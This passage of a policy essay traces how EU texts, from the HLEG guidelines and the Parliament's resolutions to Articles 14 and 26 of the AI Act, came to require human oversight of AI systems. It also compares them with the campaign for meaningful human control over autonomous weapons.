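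The December version of the rule instead required more testing as a system's *autonomy* increased. A simple program that suspends payments whenever a form is late follows a fixed rule, so it is at the bottom of the draft's scale of autonomy and would have needed relatively little testing. The April rule demands extensive testing of the same program if nobody reviews its suspensions. A sophisticated learning system can need less testing under the April rule if a caseworker carefully examines each of its proposals. The change seems to be an improvement, since even a simple program can cost a family its rent money over a late form.

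Article 36 had a similar rule of thumb about how widely and how long a weapon operates alone, but used it to argue for limits. Below some threshold, control would no longer be meaningful and the weapon would be unacceptable however well it performed in tests. The HLEG's rule has no such threshold. On its own, it would allow a developer to replace nearly all oversight with testing, although the guidelines' general warning against systems with no ethically acceptable trade-off might sometimes prevent this.

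Human control also serves to make someone responsible for decisions, and testing is a poor substitute for that. Testing can reduce the number of wrongly suspended payments, but it does not provide a person who judged the family's case and can explain the decision to them. Abbink and colleagues distinguish between preventing mistakes and making somebody fairly responsible for them, but the rule allows less oversight in exchange for more testing, as if only prevention mattered.

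### The assessment list of 2020

The guidelines ended with a trial version of the checklist. Organisations tested it from 26 June to 1 December 2019 and sent comments through a survey, interviews and an online forum, according to the European Commission. In July 2020 the HLEG published the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), as a document and a prototype web tool. Developers and deployers use it to assess their own systems.

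On oversight, ALTAI first asks users to classify their system. They can tick that a human in the loop, on the loop or in command oversees it, and that it is self-learning or autonomous, and they may tick more than one box. The other questions are practical:

- Have the people who oversee the system received specific training for it?
- Are there ways to detect and respond to harmful effects on users or on the people concerned?
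- Is there a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation?
- Are there special control measures if the system is self-learning or autonomous?

The stop button appears in the December draft and both later versions, though not in the definition of on-the-loop oversight. ALTAI's question about training was new, since neither the draft nor the April requirement covered whether overseers know how to do their job. ALTAI also has a question about over-reliance, under human agency, which for a benefits office means considering whether its caseworkers will approve whatever the software suggests.

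The list is less helpful for judging whether oversight works. The city in the example could truthfully tick "in the loop" whether its caseworkers had twenty minutes for each file or thirty seconds. Almost any organisation could tick "in command", since some manager must have decided to use the system. ALTAI is a voluntary self-assessment, so no one has to check these answers. It can still help a team that wants to find its own weaknesses, which is what the HLEG designed it for.

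### Criticism of the three forms

For the EESC, human command meant that society could put some decisions off limits to machines, not just choose between forms of oversight. In 2017 it had asked for a decision on which procedures people may hand over to AI, and Muller had proposed that humans decide wherever the risk is high. The HLEG adopted her term without this rule and left the question to be settled system by system. When the Commission later proposed the AI Act, the EESC's *Regulation on artificial intelligence* welcomed that its requirements for high-risk systems matched parts of the HLEG's guidelines. But it strongly recommended that the law reserve certain decisions for humans, in line with the committee's "long advocated" human-in-command approach.

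The legal and policy scholar Ben Green made a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world and concluded that most people cannot do what the policies expect of them. They tend to defer to the software when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right. He argued that requiring oversight therefore gives a false sense of security and lets governments adopt bad software while blaming caseworkers for its mistakes, much as the EGE had feared when it wrote of "moral crumple zones".

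Green's criticism is most damaging to in-the-loop oversight, which depends on one person's judgement under time pressure. It affects on-the-loop oversight less, because officials who compare hundreds of outcomes can notice a pattern that no caseworker would see in a single file. His remedy is close to a demanding version of human-in-command. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the proposal before the agency went ahead.

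## The Parliament's resolutions on robots and AI, 2017 to 2021

The European Parliament called for human control over civilian machines in February 2017, a year before the EGE published its statement and two years before the HLEG defined its forms of oversight. It followed with a complete draft law in October 2020 and a resolution covering weapons, courts and hospitals in January 2021. None of the three texts was binding, but in the first two the Parliament used Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it ask the Commission to propose a law. The Commission may decline but must give its reasons.

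### Human control "for civil use"

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is mainly about who should pay when a robot causes damage. The rapporteur was Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg. Parliament adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to its official summary. Under a heading that limits the principles to "civil use", the members considered it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". They also wanted "the possibility of human control and verification" built into algorithmic decisions by businesses and public authorities.

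The weapons debate is almost absent from the resolution. The members cited the EU's product liability directive, the opinions of their committees, and a study from the Parliament's science panel on the ethics of cyber-physical systems (machines that combine software with physical parts). On drones, they cited their 2015 resolution on civil aviation but not their 2014 resolution asking for a ban on autonomous armed drones. The word "meaningful" appears once, where they hope that automation will free people for better work.

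This is good evidence that European politicians could demand human control over civilian machines without taking the demand from the campaign against autonomous weapons. It isn't conclusive, because the campaign was almost four years old by then. The European Parliament's January 2017 summary of the committee report even lists autonomous weapons alongside self-driving cars as examples of machines that can operate on their own to some extent. But when the members explained what control should involve, they wrote about surgeons and drivers.

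For surgical robots, the Parliament endorsed "supervised autonomy", under which a human surgeon always makes the initial treatment plan and the final decision to carry it out. This is as strict as what Human Rights Watch had meant by a human in the loop, since the robot waits for a command. In self-driving cars, the power to take over is of little use to a driver who has too little time to react. The Parliament pointed to the reaction time a driver needs when the car unexpectedly hands back control, and asked for realistic figures on which to base safety and liability rules.

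Parliament annexed to the resolution a voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers, along with model licences for designers and users. Under the designers' licence, designers should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", as long as these are consistent with reasonable design objectives. That exception is sensible because an obvious off switch would make a pacemaker more dangerous, even though it would make a factory robot safer. Elsewhere in the resolution, Parliament warned that hacking or switching off a device inside a patient's body could be fatal.

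The members also wanted engineers to consider reversibility, which they called "a necessary condition of controllability". A reversibility model specifies which actions the robot can undo and how, so that a user can return to the last good stage of the work. The idea seems to come from ordinary software, where people undo edits and restore backups. Because nobody can undo an airstrike, the condition would make little sense for weapons.

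The resolution mentions weapons only as something civilian robots should not become. Users may not modify a robot to function as a weapon, and Parliament wanted the EU's export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses to apply to robotics.

The EGE's principle of autonomy resembles the elements that Roff and Moyes had proposed in 2016, and this resemblance is one of the links between the EGE and the weapons debate. The designers' licence in the Parliament's annex weakens that link. In it, the Parliament had already asked designers of civilian robots for transparency, predictability and a kill switch, so the EGE could have taken these demands from the annex instead.

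Catelijne Muller also used the phrase "at all times" when she explained the EESC's opinion of May 2017. She could have taken it from the resolution, which was three months old when the EESC adopted its opinion, but the phrase is common enough that she could have chosen it independently.

Besides human control, the members proposed compulsory insurance and a fund to compensate victims, because nobody may be able to foresee what a robot that learns from experience will do. They also asked the Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated robots could one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, but noted that for now a human must be responsible. A year later the EGE rejected any transfer of responsibility to robots.

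### A draft law with "full human oversight"

By 2020 the HLEG had finished its guidelines and the Parliament wanted a law. On 8 October its Legal Affairs Committee tabled the *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020). The report, by the Spanish socialist Ibán García del Blanco, had a draft regulation attached. The Parliament adopted the resolution on 20 October by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020).

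Article 7 of the committee's draft requires people to develop, deploy and use high-risk technologies in a way that "guarantees full human oversight at any time" and allows "full human control to be regained when needed", including by altering or halting the technology.

The word "regained" implies that people may give up control in the meantime. On this reading, somebody always watches the system and takes over if something goes wrong. This is roughly what Human Rights Watch means by "on the loop", and it is stricter than the HLEG's version of the term. But "full" is hard to interpret, since the draft defines fifteen terms, including "user" and "bias", but not "oversight" or "control".

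In a recital of the draft regulation, the committee wrote that decisions made or informed by AI should remain subject to "meaningful human review, judgment, intervention and control". The committee also wrote that, however complex the technology, its deployer or user should at least be able to shut it down safely, alter or halt it, or return it to an earlier, safe state when it might break the law. The recital covers all AI, whereas Article 7 covers only high-risk systems, but a recital imposes no duty by itself.

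The recital's four nouns make its origin hard to identify. "Control" and "judgment" were both in the grid of competing terms that the CCW expert group's chair compiled in 2018. "Review" and "intervention" are closer to the language of appeals against automated decisions. The drafter could have taken words from both debates to satisfy everybody.

In the resolution itself, the members used "meaningful" for civilian AI mainly when they discussed public authorities. They wrote that any decision AI makes in the exercise of public power should be subject to "meaningful human intervention and due process". They also wrote that AI should never replace humans in issuing judgments, and that decisions on bail or probation must always involve human judgement. They extended this requirement to decisions with legal effects for a person that are "based solely on automated processing", a phrase from EU data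 protection law. In these passages, the human examines an individual's case, as a caseworker or judge would, and the reasoning does not depend on the weapons debate.

The committee's demands are not entirely consistent. In one paragraph, it accepted such systems where fundamental liberties are at stake if human review is "possible or systematic", though a review that is only possible may never take place. Two paragraphs later, it opposed letting AI autonomously make public decisions that directly and significantly affect citizens' rights.

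In the earlier example, a city's software can suspend housing benefit. If it did this overnight, while the office was empty, it would arguably violate Article 7 because nobody would be overseeing it. If the caseworkers found a mistake in the morning, they would have to be able to stop the software. Under the recital, they should also be able to return it to its earlier state, although that would not by itself pay a family's rent. The paragraph on public decisions is stricter than either, since it would bar the software from suspending a payment by itself.

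National authorities would have assessed high-risk systems and issued a "European certificate of ethical compliance" to those that complied. The HLEG had left organisations to assess themselves, but under this scheme a city that claimed to have a human in the loop would have had to convince a national authority.

### The sources of the 2020 text

The committee cited the 2017 resolution on robotics, the 2018 resolution on autonomous weapons and the HLEG's guidelines, but not the EGE. The adopted text still cites the guidelines and the weapons resolution (European Parliament, 2020, Romanian version).

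The HLEG clearly influenced the committee. In a paragraph on international cooperation, the committee asked everyone to commit to "human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety" and the rest of the HLEG's seven requirements, mostly in the HLEG's own words. The draft regulation also calls for a "fall-back plan", as the HLEG's guidelines did.

Parltrack's *134 Amendments of Adrián VÁZQUEZ LÁZARA related to 2020/2012(INL)* also includes a proposal by this Spanish member that combines the HLEG's phrase "human agency and oversight" with the retrieval of human control at any time. The committee's text has a close variant, under which high-risk AI should allow for "human agency and democratic oversight" and "the retrieval of human control when needed". The word "democratic" restores the role for society that the HLEG had dropped from the EESC's idea of human command.

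The provision on returning a system to an earlier state probably came from the 2017 resolution. The same committee handled both texts, the second cites the first, and the idea is unusual enough that two groups of drafters would be unlikely to think of it separately. The Parliament therefore had its own approach to human control, which began with robots and liability, and it added the HLEG's terms in 2020.

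### Civilian terms in the passages on weapons

The October 2020 report also has a long section on defence, in which the committee repeated the Parliament's call for a ban on autonomous weapons that can strike "without meaningful human control", and added that they must respect "the human-in-the-loop principle". The committee demanded "meaningful human monitoring and control over any weapon system".

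Some language also moved from civilian AI to weapons. In 2017 the members wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records data on every transaction the machine carries out. In 2020 the committee used almost the same words to ask for a "black box" in military AI that records every data transaction. It also wanted commanders to follow the "human-in-the loop, human-on-the loop and human-in-command principles". These are the HLEG's three forms of oversight, in the same order.

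The borrowed terms made the demand on weapons less precise. The committee placed the three principles "at the military leadership level", whereas Article 36 had wanted human control over each individual attack. A general who decides when and how the army uses a weapon commands it, but may know nothing about a particular target. The committee partly made up for this by requiring that humans be able to detect when a system leaves its assigned mission or escalates a conflict, and to disengage or deactivate it. This power to stop the machine is much like the one in Article 7.

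The committee also welcomed the HLEG's position on autonomous weapons. The HLEG had copied that position from the Parliament's 2018 resolution, so the two documents are not separate endorsements of meaningful human control.

The committee did not want to separate military from civilian AI. It regretted that the Commission's February 2020 white paper on AI had ignored military uses, and asked for a working group on security and defence within the HLEG. The scope article of the committee's draft regulation contains no exemption for military systems. If the authorities had classed a targeting system as high-risk, it would on paper have needed the same "full human oversight" as hiring software, although a law based on the EU's powers over the internal market could hardly have governed how armies fight.

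### Weapons, courts and hospitals in one resolution

While García del Blanco was finishing his report, Gilles Lebreton, a French member of the far-right Identity and Democracy group, was rapporteur for another in the same committee. *European Parliament’s Report on Artificial Intelligence* quotes his aim of making recommendations for "three areas of state sovereignty: military, justice, and health". Lebreton grouped these areas because governments are responsible for all of them, whereas the EGE had treated weapons and civilian systems together because their software is similar. Government responsibility for all three areas does not show whether they need the same kind of control.

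The committee's report nevertheless applied one standard to military and civilian AI. Its summary, European Parliament (2021), places both under "meaningful human control", with a human who has the means to correct, halt or disable them. This is the clearest case of a European body using the campaigners' phrase for both weapons and civilian systems. The Parliament's press officers, however, did not use the phrase consistently.

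| Document | AI in general | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the committee's report, January 2021 | "Meaningful human control", for civilian and military AI | The same standard |
| Press release on the committee's vote, December 2020 | "Meaningful human control" | "Human control" |
| Press release on the plenary vote, January 2021 | "Human control" | "Meaningful control and judgement" |

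In December, the Parliament's press release used "meaningful" for AI in general and left it out for weapons. In January, the release reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence* did the reverse. Article 36 had introduced the word to separate a stricter standard from a looser one, but the press officers evidently did not regard it as a technical term with that purpose.

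The releases also describe the weapons policy differently. According to the first, members considered autonomous weapons lawful only as a last resort and only under human control. The second calls for an EU strategy to prohibit them. The first position contradicts the definition in the Parliament's 2018 resolution, by which a weapon under meaningful human control would not be a lethal autonomous weapon. The two positions are compatible only if "autonomous weapon" means any weapon that *can* select and attack targets by itself, which is closer to the HLEG's earlier rewording of the definition.

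The members wanted humans to play different roles in different uses of AI. For AI in general, they asked that people be able to correct or disable a system that behaves unexpectedly, which allows the machine to act before a person intervenes. For weapons, they wanted a human to decide to select the target and use lethal force, and for courts, they similarly wanted a human to make the final decision. Wahl (2021), in *EP Input on AI*, adds that they wanted AI only to assist people in making decisions or taking action in any field run by the state, above all justice.

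The resolution therefore groups judges with soldiers and separates both from most civilian software. That seems a better division than one between civilian and military uses. A prison sentence and an attack both gravely harm a particular person, who is owed a decision by someone responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's argument from basic rights supports this division, as does the EESC's demand to reserve some decisions for humans.

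The military wording probably came from the Foreign Affairs Committee. The cover of the European Parliament's *Rapport sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2021) lists the Estonian liberal Urmas Paet as the author of that committee's opinion, and he had also written its opinion on the October text. In October, the Legal Affairs Committee wanted military leaders to be able to assume "full responsibility and accountability for the use of lethal force". In January, according to Janes' *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI*, humans had to "exert meaningful control" over military AI so that they could "assume responsibility and accountability" for its use. Both texts pair "responsibility" with "accountability", though that pairing is common. *European Parliament's New Guidelines on Military and Non-Military use of AI* also places the committee's work in the series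 that began with the Parliament's resolutions on armed drones and autonomous weapons.

The civilian half had other sources. Parltrack's *Activities of David CORMAND related to 2020/2013(INI)* lists an amendment by Cormand, a French Green, to one of the committee opinions. According to the amendment, Directive 2018/958 implies that humans must always remain in control of decisions that could endanger the public interest or harm people. The directive is a surprising authority for human control over AI, because it requires governments to check that new rules on access to professions are proportionate. One possible link is that governments reserve medicine and law for qualified people because mistakes can do serious harm, and that reasoning can lead to human control without any reference to weapons.

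### The divided vote of January 2021

The Parliament adopted Lebreton's report on 20 January 2021 by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary. Janes called this "overwhelming", but only 53 percent of the members who took part supported the resolution. In October 2020, 81 percent had supported García del Blanco's report, and about the same share had supported the 2018 weapons resolution.

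The totals don't show which groups voted against the report or why. Disagreement over human control probably wasn't the reason, because three months earlier nearly the same Parliament had accepted meaningful human control over weapons and human judgement in courts by a very large majority, and the Legal Affairs Committee had approved Lebreton's text by 16 votes to 4. Some members may have objected to passages on defence, which made up much more of this resolution than of the previous one.

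The rapporteur's party is a more likely reason. Most other groups in the Parliament avoided cooperating with Identity and Democracy, and a vote for the report would have given the group a success. The day after the vote, Lebreton claimed that success for his party, the Rassemblement National, by announcing the final adoption of "the RN report". If this explanation is right, the result is a poor measure of how many members wanted human control over AI. The result would still have made the resolution less useful to anyone who wanted to cite it as the will of the Parliament.

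### The Commission's replies

Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, called the 2017 resolution a crucial report and agreed that Europe needed a coherent approach, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*. He also pointed to SPARC, the EU's partnership with the robotics industry, which already looked into ethics and law. The Parliament had asked for a directive on liability and a European agency for robotics and AI. In 2018 the Commission instead published a strategy on AI and appointed the HLEG.

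The October 2020 resolution had a more tangible result. Six months later the Commission proposed the AI Act, the kind of binding law the Parliament had asked for, though not the text it had drafted. The Act cites the resolution in a footnote, reproduced on the web page *Recital (5)*. The footnote shows that the Act's drafters knew about the Parliament's request, including its draft article on full human oversight, but not that they used the article. In the communication that accompanied the proposal, the Commission presented the law as a step towards the "ecosystem of trust" it had planned itself.

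The Commission excluded military systems from its proposal, although the Parliament had complained in October that the white paper left out military uses and had asked again in January for common principles that included them. According to the Parliament's file on the procedure, the Commission formally responded to the January resolution on 9 July 2021, eleven weeks after publishing the proposal.

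## Human oversight in the AI Act, clause by clause

The Commission outlined its own oversight requirement in its February 2020 white paper on AI, eight months before the Parliament sent it a draft law in October. The requirement became Article 14 of the proposed AI Act in April 2021, and most of the article remained after three years of negotiation. Several of its clauses closely match earlier texts, especially the HLEG's guidelines. None of the clauses uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners had coined for military systems, and the Act exempts those systems.

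### Four forms of oversight in the white paper

The European Commission wrote that its requirements took the HLEG's guidelines into account, and its passage on oversight opens with a sentence that also appears in them: human oversight "helps ensuring that an AI system does not undermine human autonomy". The Commission probably copied the wording, since both versions contain the same grammatical error, "helps ensuring".

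The Commission did not keep the HLEG's terms (in the loop, on the loop and in command). It described four forms of oversight instead, as examples rather than a complete list:

- **Approval beforehand.** The system's output has no effect until a human has reviewed and validated it. For example, only a human may reject an application for social security benefits.
- **Review afterwards.** The output takes effect at once, but a human can review it later, as when software turns down an application for a credit card.
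- **Live monitoring.** A human watches the system and can intervene in real time and deactivate it, for instance with a stop button in a driverless car.
- **Limits set at the design stage.** A driverless car stops when visibility is too poor for its sensors, or always keeps a certain distance from the vehicle ahead.

The Commission's descriptions are clearer than the HLEG's definitions. In 2012, Human Rights Watch had used "human in the loop" to mean approval beforehand, whereas the HLEG had required only the capability to intervene. The Commission's live monitoring includes the power to stop the system, which the HLEG had left out of its definition of on-the-loop oversight. The Commission came closer to the distinctions in the weapons debate but dropped the shared vocabulary. It cited no weapons source here, and anyone who describes concretely what the human does would probably arrive at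 similar distinctions.

Design limits are "oversight" only in a broad sense, since a car can be built to stop in fog without anyone watching. They resemble the limits on area and time that the campaign group Article 36 wanted for weapons, and they fit the theory of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which takes a system's surroundings into account.

The white paper has no equivalent of human-in-command, the form of oversight that covered whether to use a system at all. The Commission raised that question only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, and promised a European debate on which circumstances, if any, might justify its use.

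The Commission also narrowed the range of systems covered. The EGE's principles had covered all "autonomous" technology, but the white paper's requirements would apply only to high-risk uses, generally those where both the sector and the use involve significant risks. Software that schedules hospital appointments would normally be exempt even though healthcare is a risky sector. Recruitment software would always count as high-risk. Each duty would fall on whoever was best placed to address the risk, so the Act now divides oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

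The *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI* from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) suggested requirements to ensure "the efficacy of human oversight". It also asked the Commission to specify which form of oversight each area needed. The Act includes some requirements for effective oversight but almost never specifies which form an area needs.

### From the proposal to the final text

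In the memorandum attached to its April 2021 proposal, the Commission wrote that it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the HLEG's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tested. This statement covers the requirements as a group, so it doesn't establish where each clause came from.

The European Commission's impact assessment compared several kinds of law, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI. The Commission chose binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. The strictest option would have required human oversight even for a program that recommends music, which is hard to justify if the purpose is to protect people's safety and basic rights.

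Article 14 does not include the white paper's four forms of human oversight. The Commission instead listed what the people overseeing a system must be able to do, and left open whether they must approve its output in advance. The design limits appear in a recital, which mentions built-in constraints that the system cannot override. The Act classifies software that decides on essential public benefits as high-risk, but Article 14 does not keep the rule that only a human may refuse social security benefits.

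The Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The most ambitious amendment on human oversight was a new Article 4a, later published with the others in the Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024). It would have required everyone covered by the Act to make their "best efforts" to follow six general principles, beginning with human agency and oversight. These were the HLEG's seven requirements without accountability. Unlike Article 14, Article 4a would have applied to all AI systems.

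The Parliament and the Council did not keep this article. In the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) the principles are in recital 27, which names the HLEG, restores accountability and calls all seven non-binding. Most of the Parliament's definition of human agency and oversight also survives there, including the demand that systems work in a way that humans can "appropriately" control and oversee. The Act's drafters therefore did use the language of human control for civilian AI, but only in a recital. (Since July 2026 the Act has had an Article 4a, but it concerns the use of sensitive data to detect bias.)

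Article 14 itself also changed in smaller ways. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, which hardly anyone could do with a large neural network. The final text requires them to "properly understand" the relevant ones. It also drops the words "as soon as possible" from the requirement that overseers be able to detect and address malfunctions. Parliament had wanted particular attention paid to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect people, using the same phrase from data protection law as it had in 2020, but the final text leaves this out.

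The European Parliament reports that it approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules.

### The clauses of Article 14 and their nearest sources

Article 14 of the AI Act has five paragraphs, as shown on the European Commission's web page *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to July 2026. The table compares each duty with the nearest earlier text discussed so far. "Strong" means that the two texts share distinctive wording, or that the duty closely matches a document the drafters say they used.

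| Provision | Duty | Nearest earlier text | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | Design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use | The white paper's oversight requirement | Strong for the requirement, weak for the wording |
| 14(2) | Aim oversight at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that other requirements leave over | The HLEG's remark that oversight supports other safety measures | Weak |
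| 14(3) | Match the measures to the risks, the level of autonomy and the context; build them in or specify them for the deployer | The HLEG's rule that oversight varies with the use and its risks | Moderate |
| 14(4)(a) | Enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor it | The white paper's demand that deployers receive information on "capabilities and limitations" | Moderate |
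| 14(4)(b) | Enable them to remain aware of automation bias | The question on over-reliance in the HLEG's 2020 assessment list | Moderate for the idea, none for the term |
| 14(4)(c) | Enable them to interpret the output correctly | The HLEG's demand that users understand the system | Weak |
| 14(4)(d) | Enable them not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output | The HLEG's definition of human-in-command | Strong |
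| 14(4)(e) | Enable them to intervene, or to stop the system safely | The white paper's live monitoring and the HLEG's checklists | Strong |
| 14(5) | Have two people confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it | None | None |

The four elements that Roff and Moyes proposed for weapons in 2016 would appear in this table only as weaker alternatives. Their "accurate information for the user" resembles the duty to let overseers understand the system, and their "timely intervention" resembles the duty to let them stop it. But in both cases the Commission is known to have had a civilian document that is closer in wording and date.

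The drafters wrote the article as one rule for medical devices, exam software and border control, so they could hardly have kept the detail of a weapons rule even if they had started from one. Neither the missing detail nor the ordinary words the two rules share are therefore good evidence of whether the article derives from a weapons rule.

### Deciding not to use a system

Article 14(4)(d) comes closest to the HLEG's wording. The HLEG's definition, reproduced on the web page *Human Agency and Oversight*, covers the ability to decide when and how to use a system "in any particular situation", which can include deciding not to use it or ensuring "the ability to override a decision made by a system". Under the Act, the overseer must be able, also "in any particular situation", to decide not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

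The AI Act and the guidelines put the same three ideas in the same order: a particular situation, the choice not to use the system, and the power to override it. Data protection practice could explain the power to override a decision, but not the other two ideas. Given this overlap and the Commission's statement that it derived its requirements from the guidelines, the Commission almost certainly borrowed the clause from them.

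The HLEG very probably took "human-in-command" from the EESC, so Article 14(4)(d) can be traced mainly to a debate about work and society. The EGE's phrase "whether, when and how to delegate" may also have influenced the clause, but none of the clause's wording is distinctive of the weapons debate.

The Act strengthened the HLEG's version of human oversight in one respect. The HLEG's final guidelines made the power to override a decision optional, but the Act requires providers to make an override possible where appropriate and proportionate. This restores much of what the HLEG had weakened after its first draft.

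The other change narrowed the idea of human command, which had originally included the choice of whether to adopt a system at all. Article 14 gives the decision to the person assigned to oversight, for one situation at a time. A caseworker can disregard the software's advice for one family but has no say in whether the city should have bought the software.

Recital 61, on courts, comes closer than Article 14 to reserving some decisions for humans. Under the recital, AI may support judges, but the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". The Parliament had asked for the same in 2020 and 2021. Article 14 contains no such rule for judges.

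### Stop buttons, automation bias and second opinions

The stop button has a clear civilian history. Factories had emergency stops long before any of the texts discussed here. A stop button appears in the HLEG's checklists from December 2018 onwards, and the white paper refers to "a stop button or procedure", which became "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" in Article 14(4)(e). The white paper and the Article also give the overseer the power to intervene. The EGE had wanted users to be able to "intervene or terminate", and the Pentagon's 2012 directive lets operators of supervised weapons end an engagement, but neither document mentions a button.

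The final text requires that the system "come to a halt in a safe state", wording that the Parliament added. For example, if a passenger presses the stop button in a driverless car on a motorway, the car should slow down and pull over rather than stop dead in its lane. In 2023 the Parliament also proposed an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risk. The negotiators left this out, perhaps because the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" already allows for it.

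Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Psychologists coined the term in the 1990s while studying pilots and cockpit computers. The campaign group Article 36 described the problem in 2013, and the HLEG asked about over-reliance in its 2020 assessment list. The Commission most likely got the idea from the HLEG, whose work it was using, but could also have taken it from the research.

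The clause on automation bias is also the hardest to comply with, because a provider can build and test a stop button but can't guarantee that users will stay aware of the bias. The Act requires only that the system "enable" people to remain aware, so a warning in the manual might satisfy a literal reading. A better design could ask caseworkers for their own assessment before showing them the software's, though this would take longer.

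Article 14(5) applies to remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The white paper had announced special requirements for this technology but did not mention a second person, and the HLEG's forms of oversight include no similar rule. The two-person rule in nuclear forces, the two signatures required by banks, or the second examiner in fingerprint laboratories could have inspired the clause, but the Act cites none of them.

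This part of Article 14 is the closest in substance to what the NGO Article 36 wanted for weapons in 2013. It requires people to examine a particular case and take a positive step before anyone acts against the person concerned. The rest of the article requires only that people be able to intervene.

The drafters then allowed an exception where the second check may matter most. National or EU lawmakers can drop it for police, migration, border control or asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. A shop that uses such a system to recognise a banned customer could therefore face a stricter rule than a border guard deciding whom to detain. The exception came from the position of the member governments in the Council, which Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) includes in its comparison of negotiating texts.

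### The deployer's duties in Article 26

Article 14 mostly binds providers. A city that buys software is a deployer, and its duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The city must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. The Commission had put the quoted words in a recital of its 2021 proposal, and the negotiators turned them into a duty.

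Article 26 addresses part of the EGE's worry about moral crumple zones, because a trainee who has no right to overrule the software would not satisfy it. It also resembles half of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, since it requires overseers to be competent but not to accept that others may hold them responsible. Nobody has shown that the drafters used the theory.

Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a serious risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. They must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system if they find it is missing from the EU's database.

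In the earlier example of the housing benefits office, these duties would require the two caseworkers to have training on the software and the authority to reverse a suspension. If they learned that the software often mistook seasonal workers for fraudsters, the city might have to stop using it. But no clause in Article 14 or 26 requires a caseworker to read a file before the software suspends the payments, and none sets a minimum time per file. Deployers are free to organise their own staff and resources. A complaint that two people cannot properly oversee 800 decisions a month would have to rely on general words such as "effectively" and "necessary support".

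Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and deployers must tell people when such a system makes or assists in decisions about them. These duties improve on the HLEG's guidelines because they are legally binding, but they fall well short of the EESC's 2017 proposal that employees should help to develop the systems they work with.

Article 26 adds that police who use biometric identification on recorded material may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output. This applies even where the law waives the requirement for a second reviewer. For a targeted search, the same paragraph also requires authorisation by a court or an administrative authority, which adds oversight from outside the police.

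### The military exclusion

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether an army or a private company uses them. In the 2021 proposal it mentioned only military purposes, and the Council added defence and national security.

The lawmakers give their reasons in recital 24. Under the EU's treaties, national security is the responsibility of the member states, and defence policy has special rules. They add that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. They had therefore considered autonomous weapons, at least in general terms, and decided that the question should be handled elsewhere. One obvious forum is the CCW, where states still have not agreed on any binding rule on these weapons.

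There are good legal reasons for leaving weapons out of the Act, since an internal market law, with certificates and product inspections, is not suited to deciding when a soldier may fire. But given the history of the idea, the result is odd, because the Act requires a form of human oversight for hiring software and exam grading but not for the weapons that the campaigners wanted to control. Within EU law, a weapon is subject to such a rule only if its developers want money from the Defence Fund.

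The exclusion depends on the use, so a system can move in and out of the Act's scope. Suppose an army has software that recognises faces in drone footage. While only the army uses it for defence, Article 14 does not apply. If the border police borrow it, even temporarily, to search recorded footage for a wanted person, recital 24 brings it within the Act, and the police must ensure that it complies. If a product is sold for both military and civilian purposes, the Act covers its civilian uses from the start. The EGE's point that military and civilian software are very similar therefore has some legal consequence, though the Act applies different rules to them.

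The UN rapporteurs' sentence that the EGE wrongly attributed to the CCW was about police weapons at demonstrations. The Act does not exempt the police as it does the armed forces, but its list of high-risk police uses mainly covers evidence, profiling and assessing individuals, and does not include armed robots. Article 14 would therefore probably not apply to the weapon the two rapporteurs were writing about.

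### Parts of meaningful human control that Article 14 lacks

Article 14 leaves out several things found in Article 36's 2013 requirements and the four elements of 2016. The most important is the human decision about each use of force. In those earlier texts, an attack needed a positive human action, whereas Article 14 allows a high-risk system, except in biometric identification, to act by itself as long as somebody can intervene. This is reasonable for many civilian systems, since a medical monitor that waited for permission to sound an alarm would be dangerous. It is less obviously reasonable for software that cuts off a family's income.

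Article 14 also requires less knowledge of the situation. Article 36 wanted the weapon's operator to know about the particular target and its surroundings, whereas the civilian overseer must understand the system and its output. A caseworker could know exactly how the fraud software computes its score and still know nothing about the family. A competent official would look at the file as well, but Article 14 doesn't require it.

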